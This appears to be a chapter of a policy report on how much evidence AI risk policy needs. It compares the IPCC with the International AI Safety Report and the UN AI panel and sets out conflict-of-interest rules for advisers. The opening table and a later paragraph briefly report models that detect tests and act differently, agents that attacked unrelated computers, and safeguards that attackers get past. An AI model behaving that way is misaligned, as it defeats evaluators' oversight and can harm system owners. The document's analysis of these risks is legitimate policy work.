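The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates risks with documented harms from risks that are uncertain but could be severe. The table applies that distinction to four dangers, using evidence up to late 2026.

| Danger | Observed | Still projected |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of real people | Rapid growth in cases, with identifiable victims, including children | Further growth |
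| Cyberattacks | More attacks that use AI; a surge in newly discovered software flaws | Long failures of power, water or payment systems |
| Biological weapons | Scores above those of PhD-level experts on some tests; safeguards that users can get round | An attack that AI made possible |
| Loss of control | Models that recognise when they are in a test; agents that attacked computers unrelated to their task | A system that people cannot correct or shut down |

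Even observed evidence needs careful interpretation, as the cybersecurity data show. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that organisations had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Much of the increase may be good news, because defenders can fix the flaws they find first. However, the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent, so the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled.

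The evidence on biological weapons concerns AI models' capabilities rather than actual harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices make such weapons. This is a low standard of evidence. It may be the right one for an easy precaution against a terrible outcome, but it would be a poor basis for claiming that an attack is likely.

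The evidence on loss of control has changed most since 2023, when it was largely argument. Researchers can now watch models behave as the argument predicted, such as by acting differently when they detect a test. These observations make the early steps of the projected chain more believable. Test detection also makes the tests less reliable, because a model that behaves well in a test may not do so elsewhere. The final step, in which people permanently lose control, remains a projection.

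### How much evidence governments should demand

Bengio's panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Governments that act too early may entrench rules that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. People who disagree about AI policy each tend to stress one of these risks. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz stressed the risk of acting too early in the title *Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst*.

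In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply that a high standard of proof biases policy towards familiar, easily measured harms, because new or diffuse ones leave little evidence. Companies also hold much of the evidence about AI, and they can delay regulation by calling for more research, as tobacco and oil companies did. The three therefore want the first laws to produce evidence. Their 15 goals include registering advanced models, having outsiders assess them, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

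This is a sensible answer to what to do first, since such laws cost relatively little and would be useful even if the danger turned out to be small, but it does not settle how much evidence should justify blocking a model. The comparison with tobacco also works only in hindsight, because people who ask for more evidence are sometimes protecting an industry and sometimes right, as the Army's intelligence chief was in 1960.

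*Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) draws on interviews with 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy, including officials in Britain, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission. Several thought that governments would act only after a disaster. In late 2019 one adviser predicted this for pandemics: "Something's going to happen, and then it's going to be obvious". Others said that governments failed to act because legislators had no time to think beyond the next problem and finance ministries wanted to know the return on preparedness spending.

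Nathan and Hyams found their interviewees partly through trusted contacts, and the sample is too small to represent officials in general. People who work on emerging risks may also be unusually likely to think that governments neglect them. One interviewee said he helped a congressional aide change a few words in a directive, and that the change sent a significant amount of money to research on the ethics of a catastrophic risk. He said the member of Congress did not really care about or understand the issue. He presented this as a success, but critics of the Horizon fellowships might see it as evidence for their concerns.

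The best argument for acting on thin evidence is that some harms cannot be undone, but people who use it tend to forget that precautions can also do harm. A member of the 1976 vaccine committee later explained its reasoning to Neustadt and Fineberg with a grid of four outcomes. In the grid, a vaccination programme was good for public health whether or not a pandemic came, and avoidable harm occurred only if there was a pandemic and no programme. The grid left out people whom the vaccine made ill. An equivalent grid for AI would leave out patients who wait longer for a treatment because a rule delayed the model that could have found it.

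One way to reduce the conflict is to ask for more evidence as a measure becomes more burdensome or harder to reverse. Very little evidence was enough to justify keeping the roosters alive in 1976, but vaccinating a whole country required much more. By this standard, governments had enough evidence in 2023 to set up institutes that test AI models, but the case for forcing developers to stop training them was much weaker.

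### What makes a projection answerable

Experts are easier to trust about the future if other people can find out when they are wrong. For that, experts must first state a mechanism. Nobody could test nuclear winter as a whole, but the researchers who proposed it had set out each step, so the Kuwait oil fires could expose errors in their assumptions about smoke. A warning that AI will take over can also be broken down into steps, with claims that a model will acquire an aim its developers did not intend, hide it, gain access to important systems and resist correction. Researchers can test the first two claims now, but they can do little to test an estimate of the probability of doom that comes without a mechanism.

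A projection also needs a date, or an event that would trigger it. Ferguson's forecast of 20,000 deaths could be checked within weeks, but Sencer's "possibility" never could. The problem is worse for forecasts of extinction, because nobody would be left to confirm them, and every year of survival is compatible with a small annual risk. Forecasters can be judged only on nearer events that they say would precede extinction. Neustadt and Fineberg recommend asking experts in advance what evidence would make them change course, and what they would do instead. If a safety researcher cannot answer that question about AI, others have no way to tell when they should stop trusting the forecast.

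Outsiders need to be able to check experts' work. Anyone can compare a climate projection with published temperatures, but the missile estimates were secret, so voters in 1960 could not check Kennedy's claims. AI is closer to the missile case than it should be, because companies control access to their models and the UK institute often keeps its results private. The people checking should also come from outside the specialism. Neustadt and Fineberg found that panels of influenza experts tended towards "group think" and overselling, and wanted other scientists to check the panels' logic. Critics inside AI safety have made a similar complaint about their own small and sociable field.

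The last requirement, a penalty for error, is the hardest to get right. Sencer lost his job after a false alarm, while Kennedy won an election after repeating one. Officials who expect punishment only for false alarms will warn too late, and those who expect it only for missed disasters will warn too often. It makes more sense to penalise people for hiding their assumptions or refusing to revise them than for making a reasonable forecast that proves wrong. The EU can already fine developers of general-purpose AI models for giving regulators false information. Researchers who exaggerate a danger risk little except their reputations, and that may not deter them much when a few donors who share their fears fund much of the field.

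## The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel compared with the IPCC

Ministers rely on expert panels to review the research behind projections and rarely read it themselves. A panel's procedure affects which findings reach them and how certain those findings sound. The IPCC's procedure is the best known. The International AI Safety Report and the UN AI panel, both newer, now do similar work on AI. Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

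### How the IPCC writes an assessment

The IPCC has 195 member governments, but scientists write its reports. Three working groups cover the physical science of climate change, its effects and ways to limit it.

Governments decide what an IPCC report will cover before anyone starts writing it. In May 2017 experts met in Addis Ababa to draft outlines for all three volumes, and the member governments approved them in Montreal that September. Governments and observer organisations then nominated 2,858 people for 721 places, but the bureaus, groups of scientists whom the governments elect to run each assessment, made the final choice. They had to balance expertise against region and gender.

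The volume's 234 authors assessed more than 14,000 publications. Outside experts reviewed the first draft in 2019, and experts and governments reviewed the second in 2020. Anyone who declared relevant expertise could serve as an expert reviewer. Reviewers sent over 78,000 comments. The authors had to answer each one in writing, and review editors, who wrote none of the text, checked that they did. The IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the answers.

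The IPCC describes uncertainty in fixed terms. It rates its confidence in a finding from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how far studies agree. Where it can estimate a probability, it uses words with numerical meanings: "likely" means at least 66 per cent, "very likely" at least 90 per cent and "virtually certain" at least 99 per cent. The 2021 volume gives 0.8–1.3°C as the likely range of human-caused warming up to the 2010s. Because the terms are fixed, researchers can later check whether roughly two-thirds or more of the "likely" findings proved correct.

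In the last step, governments approve the Summary for Policymakers. Their delegates go through it one sentence at a time, and all the governments present must agree on each sentence. The authors attend and can refuse a change that contradicts their chapters. Approving the 2021 summary took two weeks of online meetings. Governments accept the much longer full report without debating each line. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) estimate in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that the whole process usually takes five to seven years.

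### What the IPCC changed after 2010

Even this much checking let through a serious mistake. The 2007 volume on the effects of climate change said that the Himalayan glaciers would very probably disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate, a claim it took from a report by the campaign group WWF. Reviewers had questioned the passage, but the volume did not properly address their comments. Governments had not examined the claim line by line either, because it was in a chapter and not in the summary.

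In March 2010 the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to examine the IPCC's procedures. The council's report, *Climate Change Assessments* (2010), concluded that the process had been successful overall but needed reform. It found that some authors had expressed high confidence in statements that were vague or had little evidence behind them. It recommended that authors give probabilities only when they had enough evidence, and that they reflect genuine controversies in the text. It also called for stricter handling of sources that had not been peer reviewed, and for review editors to make sure that authors dealt with comments.

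Governments adopted most of these recommendations over the next two years. Authors received new guidance to explain the evidence behind each confidence rating, and new rules set out how to check unreviewed sources and correct errors. The IPCC also adopted its first conflict-of-interest policy. Governments were more selective about the management recommendations. They created the recommended executive committee but did not give seats to outsiders. They limited future chairs to one term but let Pachauri continue with his second.

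Errors like the glacier mistake are a greater risk for the AI assessments, which depend much more on unreviewed sources. The UN AI panel's first report has 386 references, including company announcements, news stories and many papers that had not yet been peer-reviewed. Excluding such material would leave out much of what anyone knows about the newest models, but a panel that uses it needs some other way to catch errors. The IPCC's main method is to keep a public record of what reviewers questioned and how authors replied.

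### The International AI Safety Report

As host of the Bletchley summit, Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report. The UK government (2025) has agreed to provide the report's secretariat until participating countries find it a long-term international home. The UK institute shares this work with Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded.

The UK government described the report's guiding principles as inspired by bodies such as the IPCC. But the rules for the first report, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), gave the chair, Bengio, the final say on what the report covered, who wrote it and how they worded it. Nobody at the IPCC has these powers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the chair and the writers shared discretion over the second report's content.

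The team has more than 30 writers, and outside specialists read their early drafts. A full draft then goes to the Expert Advisory Panel, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and nonprofits. The writers accept comments "where appropriate", and the 2024 rules do not require them to publish the comments or their replies. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a member of the panel. These advisers gave only technical feedback and did not endorse any policy.

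If the advisers could not resolve a disagreement through discussion, the 2024 rules left the decision to the chair, but advisers could have their dissent noted in a footnote or appendix. Ireland's adviser did this in the interim report of May 2024, objecting that its general tone was "excessively negative". This right is modest, but it lets readers see who objected, whereas an IPCC summary does not show which government wanted different wording.

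Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the 2026 edition. They know their own models best, though they could not insist on changes. Several of the writers work for AI safety organisations such as Apollo Research. But two prominent critics of the idea that AI will soon escape human control also took part, Sayash Kapoor of Princeton as a writer and his colleague Arvind Narayanan as a senior adviser. Their involvement makes it harder to dismiss the report as the work of one network. Still, the chair, who had warned publicly of catastrophe, chose the writers without needing any outside body's approval.

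The International AI Safety Report team publishes much faster than the IPCC. It released an interim report in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. It also published two short updates in autumn 2025 because the field was changing too quickly for an annual report. The later one, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), reported that skilled attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time with ten attempts.

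The 2026 edition covers less than the first, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to concentrate on "emerging risks" from the most capable models. Bengio said the narrower focus would complement the UN panel's wider remit. The more established of the two assessments therefore no longer covers several harms that critics accuse the AI safety community of neglecting.

The International AI Safety Report does not use the IPCC's numerical scale for likelihood. It states that it is "plausible" that AI progress up to 2030 could slow, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically. That may be an honest summary of the evidence, but no outcome could prove it wrong. The 2026 edition partly makes up for this by including forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, which outsiders can check later.

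### The UN panel

The UN panel's founding document is the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any country or employer. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The panel must produce one report a year that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, and it can add short briefs on specific topics. It cannot assess military uses of AI.

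People from over 140 countries applied to join the UN panel. The Secretary-General recommended 40 applicants, and the General Assembly appointed them all by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, Britain supported the panel but urged its members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

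Britain had to ask because the resolution contains no such rules. Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recounts how this happened in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to have a limited channel for guiding the panel and a larger role in nominating its experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides could not agree on detailed principles, so they passed a vague resolution. At the IPCC, all the member governments meet to set the rules. The AI panel's members have to write their own rules while also producing a report every year.

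The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) came out on 1 July, four months after the panel's first meeting. In that time the members met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The UN had planned to present a full annual report that month but now expects the first comprehensive one in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). The preliminary report covers both the benefits and the dangers of AI in seven areas, including the economy, human rights and child safety.

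The members expressed "broad consensus" on the text, but nobody had to endorse every point. They also listed questions they could not yet answer with confidence, such as whether the time AI saves on particular tasks will add up to faster economic growth. They thought AI was lowering the expertise needed to make biological agents, but did not know how much this increased the risk of a deliberate pandemic.

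The two AI assessments have other links besides Bengio. Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany sit on the UN panel and were senior advisers to the 2026 safety report. The UN panel cites that report repeatedly and adopts its account of the "evidence dilemma". This is not improper, because the safety report is one of the most thorough reviews available. But a minister who finds the same conclusion in both documents should not treat it as two independent findings.

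Bengio has much less formal power at the UN, where he is one of 40 panel members. But he and his co-chair, Ressa, can still attract more attention than the document they helped to write. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance, Investment* quotes a joint message in which they said that AI was becoming "a weapon and a tool of domination". The other 38 members did not sign that statement, though few readers will notice this.

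### The procedures side by side

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN AI panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Hundreds of scientists; elected bureaus choose them from nominations | Chair and a team of over 30; the chair appoints the writers | 40 members; the General Assembly appoints them |
| Reviewers | Governments and any expert who registers; comments and answers are public | National advisers, senior researchers, companies, nonprofits | Members reviewed their own preliminary report; they plan wider consultation |
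| Government approval | Outline, then every line of the summary | None | None |
| Disagreement | Fixed confidence terms; governments negotiate the summary until all accept it | Writers describe disputes; advisers can record dissent | "Broad consensus"; members need not endorse every point |
| Time per report | Five to seven years | About a year, with interim updates | A year; the preliminary report took about four months |
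| Coverage | Climate science, effects and responses | Risks from the most capable general-purpose AI, and ways to manage them | Benefits, risks and effects of non-military AI |

### What governments add and what they cost

Line-by-line approval may take too long for an AI assessment. The UN panel cites an estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, it would double about ten times, or increase about a thousandfold, during a six-year IPCC cycle, so an assessment on that timetable would describe systems no longer in use.

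Government approval can also weaken the findings. When governments met in Berlin in April 2014 to approve the IPCC's summary on limiting emissions, they removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by national income, along with most of a section on international cooperation. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter behind that section, complained that governments had cut whatever might hurt their position in climate negotiations. The removed material stayed in the full report, which far fewer officials read.

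Berlin was not typical. Katharine Mach and colleagues compared drafts of several IPCC summaries in 2016 and found that government review usually made them longer, by between 17 and 53 per cent. Text shrank mainly where the subject was politically sensitive and governments could not agree. In the summary they followed most closely, most changes came before the final meeting, when authors revised their draft in response to written comments. So governments often make a summary clearer and fuller, but they are most likely to cut the passages that matter most in a negotiation.

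In return, governments find it harder to dispute the science later, because a delegate at the UN climate talks cannot easily reject a sentence that their own government has approved. Officials who have spent two weeks questioning the authors also understand the findings better than officials who receive a finished document. In *The Science of AI Is Too Important to Be Left to the Scientists*, Hadrien Pouget argues for state involvement, writing that "scientific independence is often a recipe for political irrelevance".

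The paper he wrote with Dennis and others is more cautious. It acknowledges that the IPCC has been accused of making over-optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise, and it recommends two separate assessments. The UN would run a slow, broad one written jointly by scientists and governments, while independent scientists would control a yearly report on advanced AI, published by another organisation. Pouget and colleagues wanted forecasts and scenarios in the independent report because they thought governments would be especially likely to politicise them.

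Others wanted independence for the main body too. *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* proposes a panel run by computer scientists and researchers, not "political appointees or diplomats". Despite its title, the proposal leaves out the government involvement that gives the IPCC its influence over governments. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) would give the task to the field's leading research conference. That could improve the science, but it would give governments no part in the result. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) offers a compromise in which a council of states could amend and approve the text by a two-thirds majority, so no single government could block a finding.

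The UN chose none of these versions of state approval, so AI still has no assessment that governments have approved, only two that scientists control. Pouget and colleagues had warned against a purely scientific process at the UN, fearing that it would give less attention to the dangers of advanced AI than a specialised report would, without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving every country. The closest precedent they discuss is the UN's committee on atomic radiation, whose reports governments review but do not approve. They doubted that its approach would suit AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee stays away from economic questions.

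### The American refusal

The American government's treatment of the safety report is a small test of both arguments. The January 2025 edition, prepared while Biden was president, named the Commerce Department. The United States declined to back the February 2026 edition and is not on the list of countries that nominated advisers. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but would not endorse the final version. The Commerce Department did not explain the decision.

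The refusal partly fits Pouget's argument, since American officials had no part in approving the text and so gave up little by walking away. But the administration had changed between the two editions, while the report's procedure had stayed nearly the same. The new administration also decided in January 2026 to leave the IPCC, even though American delegations had been approving IPCC summaries for more than 30 years. Approval seems to bind a government only while it still wants to take part in the process.

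The case for independence is somewhat stronger. Under the IPCC's rules, an unwilling American delegation could have delayed the summary or bargained for weaker wording, but Bengio's team published on schedule for the AI summit in India. The lack of American support was still a considerable setback, because most of the leading developers are American and no other government could do as much with the findings.

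The Trump administration's objections to the UN panel also suggest that giving states more control would not have won its support. At the appointment vote, the US representative called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The Inquirer reports that an American diplomat complained of the "nontransparent" way the UN had chosen the members and said the United States would not cede authority to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. Letting those governments edit the text would have strengthened the objection to their influence. Two Americans still sit on the panel, because members do not represent their countries.

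### Criticism of the UN panel's first report

A week after the preliminary report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published a detailed critique, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). It argued that readers could not tell how the panel had reached its conclusions, because the members had not explained how they weighed evidence, what counted as consensus or how they handled disagreements. Britain had asked the panel to publish these procedures. The critics did not oppose having a panel, since Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating one.

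Tucker and colleagues' main complaint was that the panel had smoothed over its disagreements. The members describe their mandate as documenting disagreement as well as consensus, and 40 experts from different disciplines must have disagreed about a good deal. The list of open questions only partly answers the complaint, because a question can be open without members disagreeing about it. The report does explain that economists' forecasts differ because they make different assumptions about how quickly people will adopt AI. But the executive summary's passage on losing control of AI presents no opposing view, although researchers have argued about that danger for years. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to set out competing positions and to use calibrated terms for uncertainty, as the IPCC does.

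The critics also found the panel inconsistent about evidence. Its members warn that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet the panel's claims about AI's abilities depend heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. One of the critics' examples is the estimate of how fast the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling. That estimate comes from METR, a nonprofit rather than a developer, so it is not the best example. But the broader point is sound, because a panel that reviews existing research inherits any bias in that research and should explain how it corrects for it.

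The criticism of the panel's priorities is the most relevant to the charge of capture. Tucker and colleagues thought the panel had emphasised advanced AI and catastrophe over the everyday harms of existing systems, and that this matched the research interests of some of its best-known members. They did not question those members' integrity and said they had no evidence of capture. The report only partly supports their criticism. Its executive summary discusses sexual abuse images, deaths linked to chatbots and misleading content before catastrophe, and later pages describe machine translation that turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia. But the members did not explain how they chose, so nobody outside the panel can tell why some subjects got more space than others.

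Another objection was that the panel focused too much on the weakness of existing rules and gave too little credit to laws already in force, such as the EU AI Act. Tucker and colleagues feared that this would encourage governments to act by decree. They pointed to an American export-control order that forced Anthropic to switch off two of its models worldwide for 18 days. The order illustrates the danger, but the panel's work cannot have caused it, because it dates from June, before the report came out.

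The critics asked whether states could filter the panel's reports. The United Nations says the findings are not subject to its review or approval, and the resolution gives states no vote on the text. The panel's independence from the UN itself is less clear. The UN's technology office, which has its own policy aims, coordinates the secretariat. According to Oweke, member states had not wanted that office in charge. Tucker and colleagues want a firm separation between the secretariat and the office, along with fuller declarations of panel members' interests.

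In the report, the panel's members call for continuous talks between AI developers, governments and scientists, and describe a platform based at the UN as "one promising option" for holding them. Following this advice would enlarge the role of the UN, which houses the panel. The advice may well be good, and the drafting staff answer to the panel on content, but without published records of their discussions the members cannot show how they arrived at it.

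## Conflict-of-interest rules for government advisers

The United Nations says members of its AI panel must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests, but the panel's first report included none of these disclosures. A conflict of interest is a private interest, usually financial or professional, that could bias an adviser's judgement. An adviser can have a serious conflict and still give honest and accurate advice. Most rules on conflicts are older than AI policy and deal mainly with money.

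### The American criminal ban

The main American rule is a criminal law, Section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, which forbids executive branch employees to take part "personally and substantially" in a matter that they know affects their own finances. Giving advice counts as taking part. The ban also covers matters that affect the finances of an employee's spouse, minor children, business partners or outside employer, or of any organisation with which the employee is negotiating for a job.

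The ban applies only to a "particular matter", which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009) explains with examples. A regulation for meat-packing plants counts because it focuses on an identifiable class of businesses, but a safety rule for every employer does not. By this reasoning, a decision to test one company's AI model would count, and so would a licensing rule for the few companies that develop the largest models. A national AI strategy probably would not, so an official with shares in AI companies could help write one.

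The exemption for small shareholdings covers only publicly traded shares. In the 2009 edition, officials could work on a contract or investigation if they and their immediate family owned no more than $15,000 of such shares in the companies involved. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies when the US centre began testing their models, so even a small stake in either could trigger the ban.

The person who appointed an official can waive the ban in advance and in writing. The official must disclose the interest fully, and the appointer must decide that it is too small to be likely to affect the official's work. The official's good character is not a valid reason for a waiver. Members of the public can request a copy of the waiver. The weakness is that the appointer has usually just chosen the official and wants them to be able to do the job.

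Under a second rule, *Personal and business relationships* in the Code of Federal Regulations, officials should generally stay out of a case involving a close relative, a spouse's employer, an organisation they help to run or an employer they left within the past year, if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality. The agency can still let them take part if it needs them enough. Friendship is not on the list, but in one example an official is testing a jet engine from a company division run by their lifelong best friend. The official could justifiably conclude that they should step aside.

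A note adds that the rule does not mean employees should step aside because of their political, religious or moral views. Under American rules, an official therefore does not have a conflict of interest just because they think AI may end humanity or regulation will ruin the economy.

### Part-time advisers, placements and committees

The government can hire outside experts as special government employees, who work up to 130 days in any 365-day period. Section 208 applies to them, but they are exempt from a separate ban on taking a salary from anyone else for government work. Those on advisory committees can also get a waiver more easily, because the official who appoints them only has to certify that the need for their services outweighs the potential conflict. That official may consider how hard it would be to find an equally qualified person without the financial interest. This test is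 easy to meet in AI because companies employ so many of the specialists.

Committee members may also work on general rules that affect their employer in the same way as the rest of its industry. The regulations give the example of a chemist whose company is developing an AIDS vaccine and who helps write standards for AIDS vaccine trials. This exemption covers the chemist's job but not any shares in the company.

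*Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets the rules for temporary placements such as the one that took Ben Buchanan from Georgetown to the White House. A placement can last two years, and the parties can extend it by two more. A nonprofit can take part if one of its main functions is to provide research, advice or training to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. The agency receiving the employee decides whether the nonprofit qualifies. The employee must have held a career position at the nonprofit for at least 90 days, so a think tank could hire someone in January and lend them to the government in April.

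Ordinary companies cannot use this programme. In 2002 Congress created a scheme, described in the U.S. Code's *Assignment of employees from private sector organizations*, that allowed company employees to work in an agency while their company kept paying them. Section 208 still applied to them.

Nonprofit staff on government placements are also subject to section 208. The Department of Energy's *Summary Standards of Conduct Provisions and Conflict-of-Interest Laws for IPA Assignees* requires them to file a financial disclosure report before the department approves the placement and again every year. The law treats the financial interests of the institution that lent them as their own, but not those of the foundation that funds the institution. Section 208 covers the executive branch, so it does not apply to fellows in Congress, which has its own ethics rules.

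American law takes account of advisers' opinions in one place, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which requires committees to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view they represent. The act does not list which points of view matter, and some courts have declined to judge whether a committee is balanced. The act also doesn't cover an agency's own staff, so it doesn't stop the US centre from hiring only people who fear catastrophe or only people who don't.

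### The British code

Britain relies more on guidance than on criminal law. Under the government's Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils, members serve as individual experts and do not represent their employers. They declare personal interests, such as shares and consultancy fees, and indirect ones, such as a company's grant to their university department. The committee's secretariat keeps a public register of these interests. When a relevant subject comes up, the member declares the interest again and the chair decides whether they can join the discussion.

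The code deals with research grants more directly than section 208 does, but a member who breaks it can lose their seat and does not risk a criminal record. The code applies only to committees, so it does not cover individual advisers to a prime minister or the UK institute's staff, who are civil servants with separate rules.

### International panels

Tucker and colleagues compare how three older bodies handle their experts' declarations. The table adds two AI panels.

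| Body | Who can read the declarations | Other main rule |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | A conflict-of-interest committee or other reviewers inside the IPCC | Holding a view is not a conflict if the person gains nothing from it |
| WHO | WHO staff; it discloses relevant interests around meetings and in reports | Staff can limit or exclude an expert |
| European Medicines Agency | Anyone, in a searchable database | Experts who plan to join a drug company lose their role |
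| EU AI Act's scientific panel | Anyone | Members must be independent of AI developers |
| UN AI panel | The UN; none published with the panel's first report | No more than two members from one employer |

The IPCC treats strong opinions as bias rather than a conflict of interest, and tries to balance them when it chooses author teams. The European Medicines Agency has the most open system. Its rules have to be strict because its experts' opinions can decide whether a drug goes on sale, while an IPCC author is one of hundreds and has no power over any company.

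The EU's scientific panel, which advises on enforcing the AI Act, has the strictest conflict-of-interest rules of any AI body. Its members can warn regulators that a model is dangerous, so a tie to the model's developer or to a rival would be a serious conflict. But the rules also exclude anyone now working for a developer, and those people know the newest models best.

Tucker and colleagues were also concerned about the UN panel's funders: the German, Japanese and Spanish governments and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry. The panel's report listed the funders but not the amounts or conditions of their funding. The critics wanted a standing committee with the power to make members step aside. The website that published their article disclosed that it had also received Omidyar money.

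Published declarations might make advisers' outside interests easier to find. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, is also co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit that develops safer AI. Its first donors included Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who also fund much of the work on existential risk. These ties are public and not improper, but a minister who reads the panel's report would have to look them up. The minister would also have to look up the interests of the other 39 members, most of whom are far less famous.

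### What the rules catch and miss

| Interest | American rule | Stricter rule elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | Ban, unless the holding is exempt or has a waiver | European Medicines Agency keeps people with drug company shares off its committees |
| Outside salary | Ban for full-time officials; exceptions for part-time advisers and placements | EU panel excludes developers' employees |
| Contracts | Official should step aside if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality | British committee members declare them publicly |
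| Grants to an employer | Ban only if the decision directly affects the employer's finances | British committee members declare them publicly |
| Future job | Ban once negotiations begin | European Medicines Agency acts once an expert plans to move |
| Friendship | Left mostly to the official's judgement | None of these bodies has a firm rule |
| Conviction | No conflict; committees need balance | IPCC balances its author teams |

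The rules are weakest on dependence on donors, the conflict of interest that critics of AI safety discuss most. A researcher whose institute depends on one donor has no shares to sell or contract to end, but may still hope the donor will renew the grant. Section 208 would apply only if the government's decision had a "direct and predictable" effect on the institute's income. A policy that makes AI risk more prominent might well attract donations to the whole field, but that effect is too uncertain to count.

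Hopes of a future job create a similar problem. An official who would like to join an AI company in two years has nothing to declare until the two start discussing a job. A law could not stop officials from wanting such jobs, but a waiting period after leaving government would make the jobs less attractive.

Governments have good reason not to treat an adviser's strong views as a conflict of interest. People who study a danger for years usually form a view of how serious it is, so a rule against such views would leave the government with advisers who had given the subject little thought. Whoever enforced the rule could also decide which views were disqualifying.

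### Three worked cases

Suppose a researcher leaves an AI company for the US centre but keeps $200,000 of the company's private shares. The centre then asks the researcher to test the company's next model. A bad result could delay the release and reduce the value of the shares, so section 208 would forbid the work. Testing a rival's model would also be a problem, because the regulations treat an adviser who owns shares in one drug company as having an interest in the approval of a competing drug.

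The researcher could sell the shares, get a waiver or step aside. Selling shares in a private company can be difficult, and the one-year rule on former employers would still apply after the sale. A researcher who stepped aside from every important test would have little left to do. The ethics standards in the Federal Register (2024) give a similar example for outside work, in which a biochemist who consults on hazardous materials applies for a government job writing the rules on them. The biochemist could not keep the business because it would mean stepping aside too often. In such cases the American rules work as they should, though they make it hard to recruit people from industry.

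In the second case, a federal agency borrows a policy specialist from a nonprofit to help draft guidance on testing AI models. The nonprofit gets most of its income from one foundation, which wants more testing and whose founder owns a stake in an AI company. The specialist breaks no rule, because the guidance doesn't directly affect the nonprofit's finances and the foundation is not the specialist's employer. The specialist would break the law only if, for example, the nonprofit applied to the agency for a testing contract and the specialist worked on the decision.

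The rules, even if followed perfectly, would allow nearly everything that critics dislike about the foundation's network, even though legal conduct can still do harm. An agency could ask people on placements to name their institution's largest donors, and it could borrow staff from institutions with different donors, without anyone having to prove bias.

In the third case, an evaluator at a nonprofit takes no money from AI companies and owns no shares in them, but needs their permission to test models before release. A company might not invite the nonprofit back after a harsh report. The evaluator's disclosure form would still be blank, because an invitation to test has no cash value to declare, unlike any free computing power the company might also provide.

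Governments also depend on AI companies for access to their models. Goldman (2026), in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, reports that by May 2026 the US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, under agreements with the companies that built them. Gary McGraw, who runs an AI security nonprofit, told Goldman that he feared "the foxes might be asked to guard the chicken house". Better disclosure by officials would not help, because even if they are completely honest, their institution still depends on the companies. A legal right to test the models, like drug regulators' right to see trial results, would solve this problem.

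### Christiano and Kelly

Paul Christiano's appointment to the US centre shows how a dispute about someone's beliefs can draw attention away from ordinary conflicts of interest. In March 2024, before the appointment was official, VentureBeat reported that some NIST employees were threatening to resign over it. Its anonymous sources said that his ties to effective altruism could damage the institute's objectivity, and that managers had rushed the hiring. Supporters answered that few people were better qualified. He had helped to develop the standard method for training chatbots on human feedback and had founded a nonprofit that ran early tests of advanced models. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, announced his appointment in April and called him and his new colleagues "the best in their fields", according to NIST.

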